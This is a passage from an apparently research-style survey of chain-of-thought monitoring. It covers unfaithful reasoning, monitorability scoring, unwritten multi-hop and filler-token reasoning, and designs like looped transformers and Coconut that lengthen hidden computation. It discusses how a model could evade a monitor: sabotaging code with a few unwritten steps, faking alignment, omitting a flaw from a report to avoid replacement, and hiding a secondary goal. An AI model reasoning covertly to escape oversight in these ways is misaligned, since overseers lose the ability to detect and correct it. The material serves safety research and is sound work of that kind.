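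The exact percentages depend heavily on how responses are classified. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 responses and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, but in 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it in their answers. A keyword may only show that the model repeated the hint, but the gap is still a good reason to monitor the chain of thought as well as the answer.

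Whether a model reports a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The study covered only one model solving puzzles, but if the pattern held more widely, low average reporting rates would make the danger look greater than it is, since monitors are looking for harmful influences.

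Models also give unfaithful reasons when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in models' answers to standard benchmark questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when asked the reverse, and give a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

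In August 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, replied to such results that a chain of thought can still be informative when the task requires it. A hint like "I think the answer is B" needs no working out, because the model can look it up through attention and use it within a single forward pass. These experiments therefore mostly measure the model's propensity to write its reasoning down. In a talk that November, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) said that research from METR and Google DeepMind suggested that faithfulness rises reliably with task difficulty. He thought researchers had overstated the case against chain of thought by focusing on tasks that don't need it.

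The reply defends only some uses of monitors. The hint experiments show that a model may well not mention an influence simple enough to act within one pass, and some dangerous influences may be that simple. For example, a model that believes it is being tested could behave better because of that belief without reasoning about it at length.

### How researchers score monitorability

Evidence from hints and puzzles is hard to combine because every study measures something different. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025), Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the measurements comparable. They define monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and they describe 13 evaluations of three types.

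- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and ask whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, for example a maths problem that requires one of two theorems. The monitor has to tell which one the model used.
- Outcome-property tests ask whether a monitor can predict something measurable about the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

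The monitor can make two kinds of mistake, missing a property that is there or reporting one that isn't, so the score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor correctly leaves alone. The g-mean is the geometric mean of the two, and squaring it gives

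g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything has a true negative rate of zero, so it scores 0. One that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.25.

Intervention tests have an extra difficulty, because we can't tell from a single response whether the hint caused it. Suppose a model chooses option B in 20% of runs without a hint and in 60% with one. About 20 of every 60 B answers given with the hint might have occurred anyway, so the hint must account for at least the other 40, or two thirds. The true share could be higher, since the hint may also have influenced some answers the model would have given without it. The monitor should therefore find evidence of the hint in at least two thirds of these B answers. If it finds evidence in only one third, its sensitivity measured against that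 minimum is 0.5.

A monitor with a high g-mean² can still be impractical. A monitor with a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 99% scores 0.89. If 100 of a million actions are harmful, it catches 90 of them and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. That is too many false alarms for people to investigate if each takes an hour, but it may be acceptable if the system can easily have the model try again, as Korbak and colleagues point out. The score is also weak evidence of how the monitor would perform against a model that is actively trying to evade it.

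### What the OpenAI evaluations found

Most of the leading reasoning models that OpenAI tested were fairly easy to monitor. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. But monitorability was very low in a test of whether models' reasoning reveals that they are telling users what they want to hear. Two large runs of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, didn't noticeably reduce monitorability, but OpenAI cautions that much larger runs might.

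Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. This could be because longer chains of thought contain more of the reasoning the model depends on, or because they are more likely to include something the model didn't need to write down. More capable monitors also did better, and giving a monitor more time to reason helped more when it could read the model's chain of thought.

OpenAI also tried asking models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This made the models easier to monitor, especially if they had reasoned only briefly the first time. Most of the benefit came from the new chain of thought that the model wrote while considering the question, rather than from its reply.

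The experiment most relevant to serial depth tested the effect of model size. The researchers trained a series of models whose pretraining compute (the computation spent on learning to predict text) varied by a factor of about a hundred, and made the models deeper and wider as compute increased. They then trained every model with the same kind of reinforcement learning on maths, science and coding. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability of models that solved the same share of problems.

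A small model thinking for longer could match the ability of a larger one that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A developer who planned to run a large model at low effort could therefore run a smaller one at high effort instead, though this would take more computation per answer. With the same computation, the large model would produce somewhat better results but be harder to monitor. OpenAI calls what the developer gives up by choosing the smaller model a "monitorability tax". The comparison leaves out waiting time, which may matter a lot to users because the smaller model has to write many more tokens one after another.

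We would expect this result if shallower models have to put more of their reasoning into text, as Lanham suggested in 2022. But the larger models were wider as well as deeper, so the experiment can't show that depth was the cause. The smaller models also wrote longer chains of thought, which gave the monitor more to read. The researchers trained each model only once, and one of the medium-sized models was far from the trend. A cleaner test would compare models of different depths with the same number of parameters and the same amount of written reasoning.

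### When necessary reasoning leaves something out

Even if all four premises are true and a model writes down, in clear English, the reasoning it needs for a difficult task, it may still leave out the part that would alarm a monitor. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning that has to appear in the text could be the harmless part.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, showed this with medical diagnosis. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, descriptions of patients and had it choose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases where the model needed its chain of thought, which they defined as having less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without one. Then they removed one fact at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least a thousand chains of thought to see how often the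 diagnosis changed.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, calculated in the same way as in the hint example above. A field recording a query about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never presented either fact as a reason for the diagnosis. Rationalisation can't explain this, because the model couldn't have reached these diagnoses before it started writing.

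The two facts might still have affected the diagnosis without changing the written reasoning, for instance by influencing the model's choice at the very end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took chains of thought that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex, and added the patient's sex at the point where the model had settled on a diagnosis. This shifted the diagnosis about 7% as much as when the model knew the patient's sex from the start. For the thyroxine field, the figure was about 14%. Both facts therefore had most of their effect by changing the written reasoning, even though it didn't mention them as reasons.

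The result has limits. None of the models tested had more than 31 billion parameters. The tasks were harmless, and a slight bias towards one diagnosis is very different from a plot. The scoring also treats any fact with a measurable effect on the diagnoses as one the model should mention, though the fact may have changed only some close decisions.

Bürger and colleagues propose four levels of necessity to separate these cases. The examples below are based on theirs and concern a monitor that tries to detect cheating on a coding task.

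| Level | What the model needs written reasoning for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The task is easy, and the cheat is just to copy the expected test results into the code |
| 1 | Reaching the answer, but not necessarily the cheating | The model needs to reason at length to see that the task is too hard, then cheats in the same simple way |
| 2 | The cheating too, though no steps need be mainly about it | The possibility of cheating influences the reasoning at several points |
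| 3.m | At least m forward passes in a row that are mainly about the cheating | The cheat is itself complicated and needs a plan |

In the experiment, both facts reached level 2. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable at level 3 when m is large enough, as long as training hasn't taught the model to control or garble its text. They think the earlier Google DeepMind tests, in which monitors caught nearly everything, were very likely at level 3.

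The argument from necessity therefore applies only if the reasoning about the harm itself exceeds the limit; a dangerous task can be difficult for other reasons. An agent that sabotages a large engineering project may write thousands of tokens about the engineering, which it would have to do anyway, but need only a few steps to choose where to introduce a fault. The same distinction applies to a model that fakes good behaviour in training to keep its developers from changing its goals. If it can easily tell that it is in training, it might need a long chain of thought to understand a complicated request but only a single forward pass to decide to pretend. But if it has to work out from scattered clues whether it is in training, that reasoning may also be too long to do without writing it down. Bürger and colleagues leave it to future research to measure which level real dangerous behaviour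 belongs to.

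## What models can work out without writing it down

To judge whether a harmful plan is too long for a model to work out without writing it down, we need to know how much reasoning models can do in practice in a single forward pass. Opaque serial depth gives only an upper limit, set by the model's design. A more direct measure is no-CoT capability, which is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning.

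### How capability grows when depth doesn't

Suppose a model has to calculate how many minutes there are in February of a leap year. It could recall that the month has 29 days, multiply by 24 to get 696 hours, then multiply by 60 to get 41,760 minutes, which takes three steps in a row. A model that has memorised the number of minutes in a day, 1,440, needs only two. A model that hasn't can still save a step by working out 24 × 60 while it recalls the 29 days, because neither result depends on the other. With enough training, a model may also learn to do in one layer what used to take two, as the table of merged shuffles replaced two shuffles with a single lookup.

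None of this needs an extra layer. A wider model trained on more text can store more facts and do more side by side.

Developers can also directly train models to reason without writing down the steps. In a 2024 experiment, Deng and colleagues gradually removed the written steps from a model's training examples. The model then solved more than half the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, with no visible reasoning (cited in Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*).

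### Questions with several hops

To name the river that flows through the capital of the country that won the 1998 football World Cup, a model has to get from the tournament to France, from France to Paris, and from Paris to the Seine. Researchers call each of these lookups a hop.

Each hop uses up layers because the model can't look up a country's capital before it has found the country. Suppose our 60-layer model finds France at layer 20, Paris at layer 35 and the Seine at layer 50. It then has ten layers left to produce an answer. But a model may hold a given fact in only some of its layers. If it can look up the capital of France only in layers 15 to 35, and "France" first appears at layer 40, the lookup comes too late. The model would have to write "France" before it could look up the capital.

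There is some evidence that this happens. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes work by Biran and colleagues, who found that models resolve the first hop of a two-hop question in early layers and the second in later ones. Biran and colleagues then copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could use the layers in between a second time. The model then correctly answered up to 66% of the questions it had previously got wrong.

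A right answer doesn't prove that the model made every hop. The 1998 final took place just outside Paris, so a model may have seen the tournament and the city together often enough to link them without going through France. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ruled out such shortcuts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* by training models, including GPT-4o, on made-up facts. The models couldn't combine two made-up facts, though they could sometimes combine a made-up fact with a real one. Perhaps a model stores a fact in more of its layers after seeing it thousands of times than when it has only just learned it.

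Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research went back to real facts but chose unlikely combinations. A typical question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The most common answer to any type of question would be right less than 5% of the time, so guessing doesn't help much. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, reports these scores, with and without meaningless extra text before the answer:

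| Model | Two hops | Two hops, extra text | Three hops | Three hops, extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop questions correctly. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 on these questions, although it is clearly better at maths without written reasoning.

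Models can more easily combine facts that they can look up in parallel. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would continue to struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought, and asked whether any model would be able by 2026 to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 89%. When Greenblatt added one more dependent step by asking for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36%, respectively.

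Another of Greenblatt's tests suggests that Opus 4.5 had not run out of layers. The prompt contained a table of possible answers for each hop, so the model only had to find the right rows. When the prompt also repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 got every two-hop and three-hop question right and more than three quarters of the four-hop questions. Its layers are therefore enough for four lookups in a row. It probably missed ordinary questions because it couldn't recall the right fact at the right layer, an ability that further training could improve.

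### Filler tokens

The extra text in Greenblatt's table was a count from 1 to 300. Researchers call such tokens filler because they are the same for every question and contain no information about the answer. In the grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer, 300 filler tokens add 300 columns but no rows. The model can use the new columns to look up several facts at once or try several approaches, but a chain of steps still can't pass through more than 60 layers between the question and the answer.

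In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) noted that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and maths tests when given filler tokens, such as repeated dots. They also showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, and that on some tasks it helped as much as a chain of thought. The models needed training specific to the task, and the task had to split into independent parts. For example, to find out whether any three numbers in a long list add up to zero, a model can check each trio separately. They warned that larger models might start to benefit from filler without special training.

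Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that models as early as Claude 3 Opus benefit measurably from filler tokens and from repeating the problem. On a set of fairly easy competition maths problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%. Lorem ipsum, the dummy text that printers use, worked just as well, and so did stating the problem five times. Telling the model that the numbers were there to distract it made no difference.

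Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Some of their results, with a count to 100 as filler, are below.

| Model | Arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
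| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

The effect of filler varies by model and task, and Baherwani and colleagues note that it is small compared with the benefit of a written chain of thought. Even with no filler, GPT-5.5 almost always multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly without writing down any partial products.

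That is weaker evidence about serial reasoning than it seems, because multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, none of which depends on another, followed by additions that a model can also do largely in parallel. The arithmetic expressions are more serial. One of Greenblatt's examples, from a similar set, has six operations, five of which form a chain. GPT-5.5's score on such expressions is more than four times GPT-5.2's, a jump large enough to make one suspect that something besides better unwritten arithmetic contributed. Testers usually stop a model from reasoning first by starting its answer for it. Neither model's interface allowed this, and Baherwani and colleagues caution that this may have affected the results.

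### What happens over the dots

Brauer and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to examine two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, while the models processed filler. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into token probabilities as if they came from the last layer, which gives a rough picture of what the model has computed by that point.

Suppose a model is asked to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with ten dots before the answer. It has to find 74 and 6, then add them. On questions like this, the first number typically appeared inside the model at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got a sum wrong, both numbers were usually present but the sum was missing.

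The model also relied on what it had computed over the dots. Brauer and colleagues took the KV cache for the dots from one question and put it into another. On 500 pairs of questions that differed in a single fact, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidates for the second. In 13% of pairs, the model answered the second question with the first question's answer.

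The most informative test for serial depth used short systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Without filler, the model worked out the values in order in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 filler dots, the values appeared in the same order by layer but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. We would expect this if filler adds width and only written steps add depth. Even so, dots raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these equations from 31% to 61%. The chain evidently already fit within the layers, and the extra room made the model more likely to complete it.

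Filler can also help indirectly. In one case, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication even when they blocked the filler tokens from attending to the question. The model can't have used those tokens to work on the problem, so the gain must have come from some other effect, perhaps a change in how the model distributes its attention.

A monitor that reads only text sees a row of dots in all these cases, but someone with access to the activations can see more. Brauer and colleagues gave another language model the logit lens's top 50 tokens, without the question, and it identified the hidden values in 82–94% of cases. However, neither model was trying to hide anything, and the researchers chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names. An intention to deceive might not show up as any one word.

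### Measuring unwritten reasoning in human minutes

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, so researchers convert them into a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR introduced the method for models that work normally, and Greenblatt applied it to models that must answer immediately.

Greenblatt first had to find problems that models hadn't memorised. On three well-known sets of competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% without any written reasoning and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. Greenblatt therefore collected 907 less familiar problems, mostly from American middle-school contests and Hungarian high-school competitions. Opus 4.5 then estimated how long each would take a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics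 Examination, a contest for strong high-school students.

Opus 4.5 solved around half of the problems that would take such a student three to four minutes when it was given five copies of each problem. In one of these problems, the model has to work out how many ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five and the next has three, so there are 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways. Across several models, repeating the problem made the horizon about 1.3 times as long.

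The octopus problem also shows why human minutes are a poor measure of serial steps. A student may spend most of the time looking for an approach, while a model that recognises the type of problem needs only two multiplications. A model with a horizon of three and a half minutes may therefore have skipped most of the thinking a person would do, rather than done it all in one forward pass. The times are also a model's estimates, and Greenblatt considers them close to meaningless below half a minute.

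### Getting models to do their best

Any such figure also depends on how hard the testers try. Greenblatt normally showed the model ten solved examples first. When Opus 4.5 added two facts without examples, it scored 64.7%, but repeating the question five times raised this to 84.7%. On one set of arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53% by default, 68% with repeated problems and only 32% with filler, less than half its best score.

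Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt wrote the beginning of each answer for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. This may have put the model in an unfamiliar situation and made its hop scores too low. The scores could also be too high if the service running the model sometimes failed to return its reasoning. Qwen3.5-397B gets about nine in ten multiplications right, but Baherwani and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped to nearly zero with lists of animals or fruits as filler, because it stopped using the short answer format and wrote at length.

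Most of these problems make models look less capable than they are. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do a task without writing out its reasoning, and testers should use the best result they can get from any prompt.

### Perplexity

No-CoT capability also rises as models get better at predicting text, which is what the first and longest stage of training teaches them. Perplexity measures how badly they do it. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

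perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ).

A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1, while a model that gives every correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing each time among eight equally likely tokens.

People often write down a result without the working. An invoice might list twelve prices and then a total, and to predict the total well, a model has to add the prices before writing any of it. Training on text therefore rewards a model for doing such calculations within a forward pass. Models soon learn to predict the easier tokens well, so further improvement has to come mostly from harder ones like the total. This is a plausible explanation of how models learn to reason without writing out the steps, though it may be only part of the explanation.

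The main evidence for the link comes from OpenAI. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how each stage of building a model affects two properties that might make it harder to monitor. One was no-CoT capability, or what a model can do without writing a chain of thought, which improved with lower perplexity and some changes to the architecture. The other was controllability, a model's ability to shape what it writes in its chain of thought, which reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

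In the December LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) argues that lower perplexity consistently brings more no-CoT capability, and estimates the no-CoT horizon of an internal OpenAI model at about 25 minutes (range 15 to 50). Changes in architecture can also increase no-CoT capability. GPT-6 Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once per token, and *astra is hard to monitor* attributes only part of the difficulty of monitoring it to gains in general capability.

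A correlation between perplexity and no-CoT capability doesn't show that one causes the other. Models with lower perplexity are usually larger and trained on more data, and many have more layers, so these differences could explain the correlation. The cause may not matter much for monitoring, however, because developers lower perplexity to make models better at almost everything. A company that kept perplexity high to limit no-CoT capability would have to give up much of that improvement.

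Greenblatt's data give a horizon of three to four minutes for Opus 4.5, which was new in late 2025. If that figure and the 25 minutes were on the same scale, the horizon of the best models would have doubled between two and four times in about a year. The comparison is rough, because the estimates come from different people and perhaps from different kinds of problem, and an unreleased model may be ahead of the trend. But even a much slower rise would far outpace the growth in depth, which has been about 22% a year.

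### How much planning fits between two tokens

The second premise of the safety argument is that the most worrying harms need more serial reasoning than a model can do without writing it down. This still looks sound for long projects against alert opponents, such as rogue deployments, which would take a person far more than 25 minutes to plan. It looks much weaker for an agent that sabotages an engineering project it has to write about anyway. An engineer who knew a program well might need only ten minutes to decide which line to break, and a model with a 25-minute horizon might not have to write any of that reasoning down.

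The horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time. If a plan needed five unwritten steps of that difficulty, and success on each were independent of the others, the model would get all five right about 3% of the time. A model that had to avoid getting caught would need much better odds, so it could rely on unwritten reasoning only for considerably shorter steps.

On the other hand, the horizon applies separately to each token. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of innocent engineering text makes 1,000 forward passes, each of which can draw on the whole conversation. It can't build one long hidden chain of reasoning this way, but it can reach the same short conclusion again whenever it matters, without having to remember it. For example, if a model can infer from its instructions that reporting a certain flaw would get it replaced, it could work that out each time the flaw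 came up and leave the flaw out of its report without ever writing down why.

Baherwani and colleagues tested a mild version of a hidden goal. They told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to reply "N/A" if the product met a secret condition, so the model had to check a property of the product before writing it. When the condition was that the product was odd, filler raised the share of such cases the model caught from 33.5% to 44.5% without making its multiplication less accurate. This condition is easy to check because a product is odd exactly when both numbers are, which can be seen from their last digits. When the condition concerned the remainder after dividing by three, the model caught only about one case in ten, with or without filler. Opus 4.5 could thus pursue a second aim without writing out its reasoning only if the aim was very simple, and even then it missed more than half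 the cases. The model was also following instructions, and no monitor was in place to detect the second aim.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from arithmetic, competition maths and trivia. Greenblatt suggests testing whether a model can tell in a single token that code contains a backdoor, which would be closer to the decisions that worry safety researchers. Models might be worse at such judgements than at maths, because there are fewer clear examples to learn from, or better, because the judgements may depend more on recognising patterns than on calculating. Planning that would take an expert an hour is still beyond the top of draganover's range, but the next generation of models may be capable of it if horizons really are doubling two to four times a year.

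## Designs that let more reasoning stay out of the text

Models have become better at unwritten reasoning without becoming much deeper. Developers can also raise the limit on unwritten serial computation by running more layers between one token and the next, or by feeding activations back into the first layer without turning them into text. Some of these changes only double a model's opaque serial depth, while others multiply it by a thousand or remove the limit entirely.

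### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token, feeding the activations from the last looped layer back into the first. This lets the model take more steps per token without more parameters. If the whole network runs k times, its opaque serial depth is k times as high.

The number of loops can vary from token to token. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites two designs from 2025. Geiping and colleagues built a model that gives a token more computation by running more loops, and Zhu and colleagues added a gate that learns when to stop looping. An easy token might then get one loop and a hard token four. Redwood Research thinks the most important figure to track for such models is the greatest depth they reach in practice.

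Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B as the first notable open model of this kind. It runs its 22 layers twice, so each token takes 44 layer steps. The second run almost doubles the computation but needs no extra memory for parameters. Its developers found that two runs gave the best trade-off, since further runs hardly improved the model and made training much slower.

In November 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines released a larger looped model, Inkling 2 Mini, with 26 billion parameters. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), 12 of its 24 layers run three times per token. Each token therefore takes 12 + 3 × 12 = 48 layer steps, so looping roughly doubles the model's depth.

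Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents looping as a way to reach the right answer with fewer tokens. But Artificial Analysis found that Inkling wrote about 38% more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B, an ordinary model with the same overall score, though Qwen used about 2.8 times as much computation. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show how looping affected the length of the reasoning.

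Thinking Machines also released a research version with an adjustable number of loops, which allows a cleaner test. Paul (2026), in *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Mini, a looped AI model*, reports that the model's no-CoT time horizon rose from 16 seconds with one loop to 37 seconds with three. Its score on a test of serial reasoning kept rising up to ten loops, twice as many as it used in training. With more loops, its chain of thought became shorter but stayed readable, and the model didn't become more prone to sabotage in tests. These results are mildly reassuring, but they come from the developer and concern a small model whose unwritten reasoning was weak to begin with.

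Raschka argues that looping is only a small change, because it adds computation before the next token as ordinary layers do, and a larger model might also need to write less. This is right for two loops, since a 60-layer model run twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer model. But with ordinary layers, a developer has to choose the depth before training and store every layer. If the adjustable version of Inkling has the same layout as the main one, ten loops give a model small enough to run on a laptop 132 layer steps, more than the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B.

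### Loops that share a cache

A cap on loops per token limits the hidden chain only if each loop has its own keys and values. Every run through a layer produces new keys and values. In the simplest design, the model stores them separately for each loop, and the first loop of a new token uses only those from the first loop of earlier tokens. A chain of steps can then move to later loops but never back to an earlier one, just as it can't move back to an earlier layer in an ordinary transformer.

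With four loops, however, this cache takes four times as much memory as with one. A developer could halve that by giving each token only two slots, so that loop 3 overwrites what loop 1 stored and loop 4 overwrites what loop 2 stored.

Suppose such a model processes "Black" and then "Sea". The first loop for "Sea" reads the keys and values from the third loop for "Black", which already reflect two complete runs through the network. The third loop for "Sea" then builds on these and stores its own results where the first loop of the next token can read them. Each token extends the chain by about two loops, so after 1,000 tokens the chain could be about 2,000 loops long, although no single token had more than four. The tokens could all be dots, because they only provide room for the computation.

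Developers can switch on this kind of cache sharing after training. A model trained with separate caches was not trained to use the longer path and may gain little from it, but further training with the shared cache could change that. The opaque serial depth of a looped model therefore depends on how its cache works as well as how many loops it runs.

### Continuous thought

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces written reasoning steps with the model's own activations. An ordinary model uses its top-layer activations to choose a token, then discards them. Coconut feeds them straight back into the first layer as if they were the embedding of the next token. The model can repeat this many times, with each step starting from the result of the last, before it goes back to writing words.

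A continuous thought can pass on far more information than a token of text. If a model's width is 4,096 and each number has 16 bits, one continuous thought holds 65,536 bits, whereas a token holds about 17. A model might use the extra room to keep several possibilities open at once. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) cites a proof about finding out whether one place can be reached from another in a network of one-way streets. A transformer can solve this problem with a number of continuous thoughts proportional to the size of the network, while the known method with written steps needs a number proportional to the square of that size. For a network of 1,000 junctions, that could mean thousands of continuous thoughts instead of millions of written steps.

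If people can't read the continuous thoughts, every one of them adds a full forward pass to the hidden chain. Suppose a forward pass has a depth of 5,000. When the model reasons in text, its opaque serial depth stays at 5,000 however much it writes. Running the whole network four times per token raises it to

4 × 5,000 = 20,000,

while 1,000 continuous thoughts in a row raise it to

1,000 × 5,000 = 5,000,000.

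The continuous thoughts therefore allow a hidden chain 250 times as long as the four loops do. At the recent growth rate of 22% a year, ordinary transformers would take about seven years to become four times as deep and about 35 to become 1,000 times as deep.

In their formula for Coconut, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that continuous thoughts are unreadable. They leave open whether this is true, because a tool such as the logit lens might translate the thoughts into words.

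Soft tokens are closer to text. Each is a weighted average of token embeddings, so a model that gives "left" a probability of 60% and "right" 40% feeds back a 60-to-40 mixture of their embeddings instead of choosing one. Only one of the two groups measuring depth accepts soft tokens as readable. By Redwood Research's rules, 1,000 soft tokens also give a depth of five million.

Abstract chain of thought, which Ramji and colleagues introduced in 2026, goes back to choosing one token at a time, but from an additional vocabulary that has no set connection to human language. With 1,024 new tokens, each could carry at most ten bits, less than an ordinary word. Redwood Research still multiplies the depth by the number of steps, because the tokens get their meaning only from training. It considered a simpler rule that would count any sufficiently narrow channel as readable, which would have treated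 abstract tokens like English. It expects designs like Coconut to start outperforming written reasoning at a smaller scale than abstract tokens would, so the simpler rule might still catch the designs that developers are most likely to use.

### Passing hidden states alongside the text

A model can also keep writing ordinary text while it passes activations from token to token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call the intermediate results of an ordinary transformer "depth-frozen", because later tokens can use them only in higher layers. Their design sends the top layer's activations back to the first layer together with the token the model has just written. If e is the embedding of that token and h the activations, the next input is

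(W_H · h) ⊙ σ(W_G · e),

where W_H and W_G are learned tables of weights, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The token thus acts as a set of volume controls that determine how much of each part of the hidden state gets through. This adds less than 1% to the work of writing a token.

Wang and colleagues point out that their design does not deepen the total computation. Writing 1,000 tokens with a 60-layer model takes 60,000 layer steps with or without the feedback. But in an ordinary transformer, the computation has to pass through a readable token every 60 steps, and the feedback lets it run through all 60,000 without doing so. Opaque serial depth therefore rises about 1,000-fold, as with Coconut, even though the output still looks like ordinary text.

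A full-bandwidth transformer might be harder to monitor than Coconut, because it can write a complete and plausible chain of thought while doing other reasoning that doesn't appear in the text. Coconut's continuous thoughts leave an obvious gap where the written reasoning would have been.

Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters and found, as they had expected, that feedback often shortened the models' reasoning. The effect was weaker when the prompt included worked examples and after training on instructions. They attribute this to the examples, which came from ordinary step-by-step writing and taught the models to return to that fuller style. Training a model on its own answers might keep the reasoning short, but they left this for later work.

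Xiong and colleagues take the idea further by letting every part of every layer draw on all the deeper results from the previous token. They found that feedback worked best from a block below the top, the seventh in a model with eight blocks of layers and the eighth in one with ten. The last block specialises in choosing the next word, which the model receives as text anyway.

### Recurrent and state-space layers

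Classical recurrent networks also carry a hidden state from token to token, but they add less depth than Coconut does. In the grid of tokens and layers, a chain of steps in a recurrent network can move up a layer or right to the next token. It can never move back down, so it has at most L steps up and T steps to the right, where L is the number of layers and T the number of tokens. Each step takes about log D rounds for a width of D, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the depth as

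O((L + T) log D).

With Coconut, the serial chain returns to the first layer after every thought, so its length is the number of layers (L) multiplied by the number of tokens (T), rather than their sum. For 60 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 60,000 layer steps instead of about 1,060.

If we ignore constant factors, we can compare the formula with the one for transformers, L(log T + log D). With 60 layers and a width of 4,096, the transformer's figure rises from 1,320 for 1,000 tokens to 1,740 for 100,000, while the recurrent network's rises from 12,720 to about 1.2 million.

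Mamba, a design from 2023, is the best-known state-space model. It also updates a hidden state with every token, but the updates are simple enough for a computer to merge, as it merged the shuffles of the five cups. Suppose one token doubles a number in the state and adds 3, and the next multiplies the result by 5 and adds 1. A single update that multiplies by 10 and adds 16 has the same effect. Merging updates in pairs takes ten rounds for 1,024 tokens. The updates can be merged because each layer can calculate all its multipliers from the tokens' activations before it calculates the state. A classical recurrent network applies a curved function to the state at every step, so two of its updates don't combine into another simple one.

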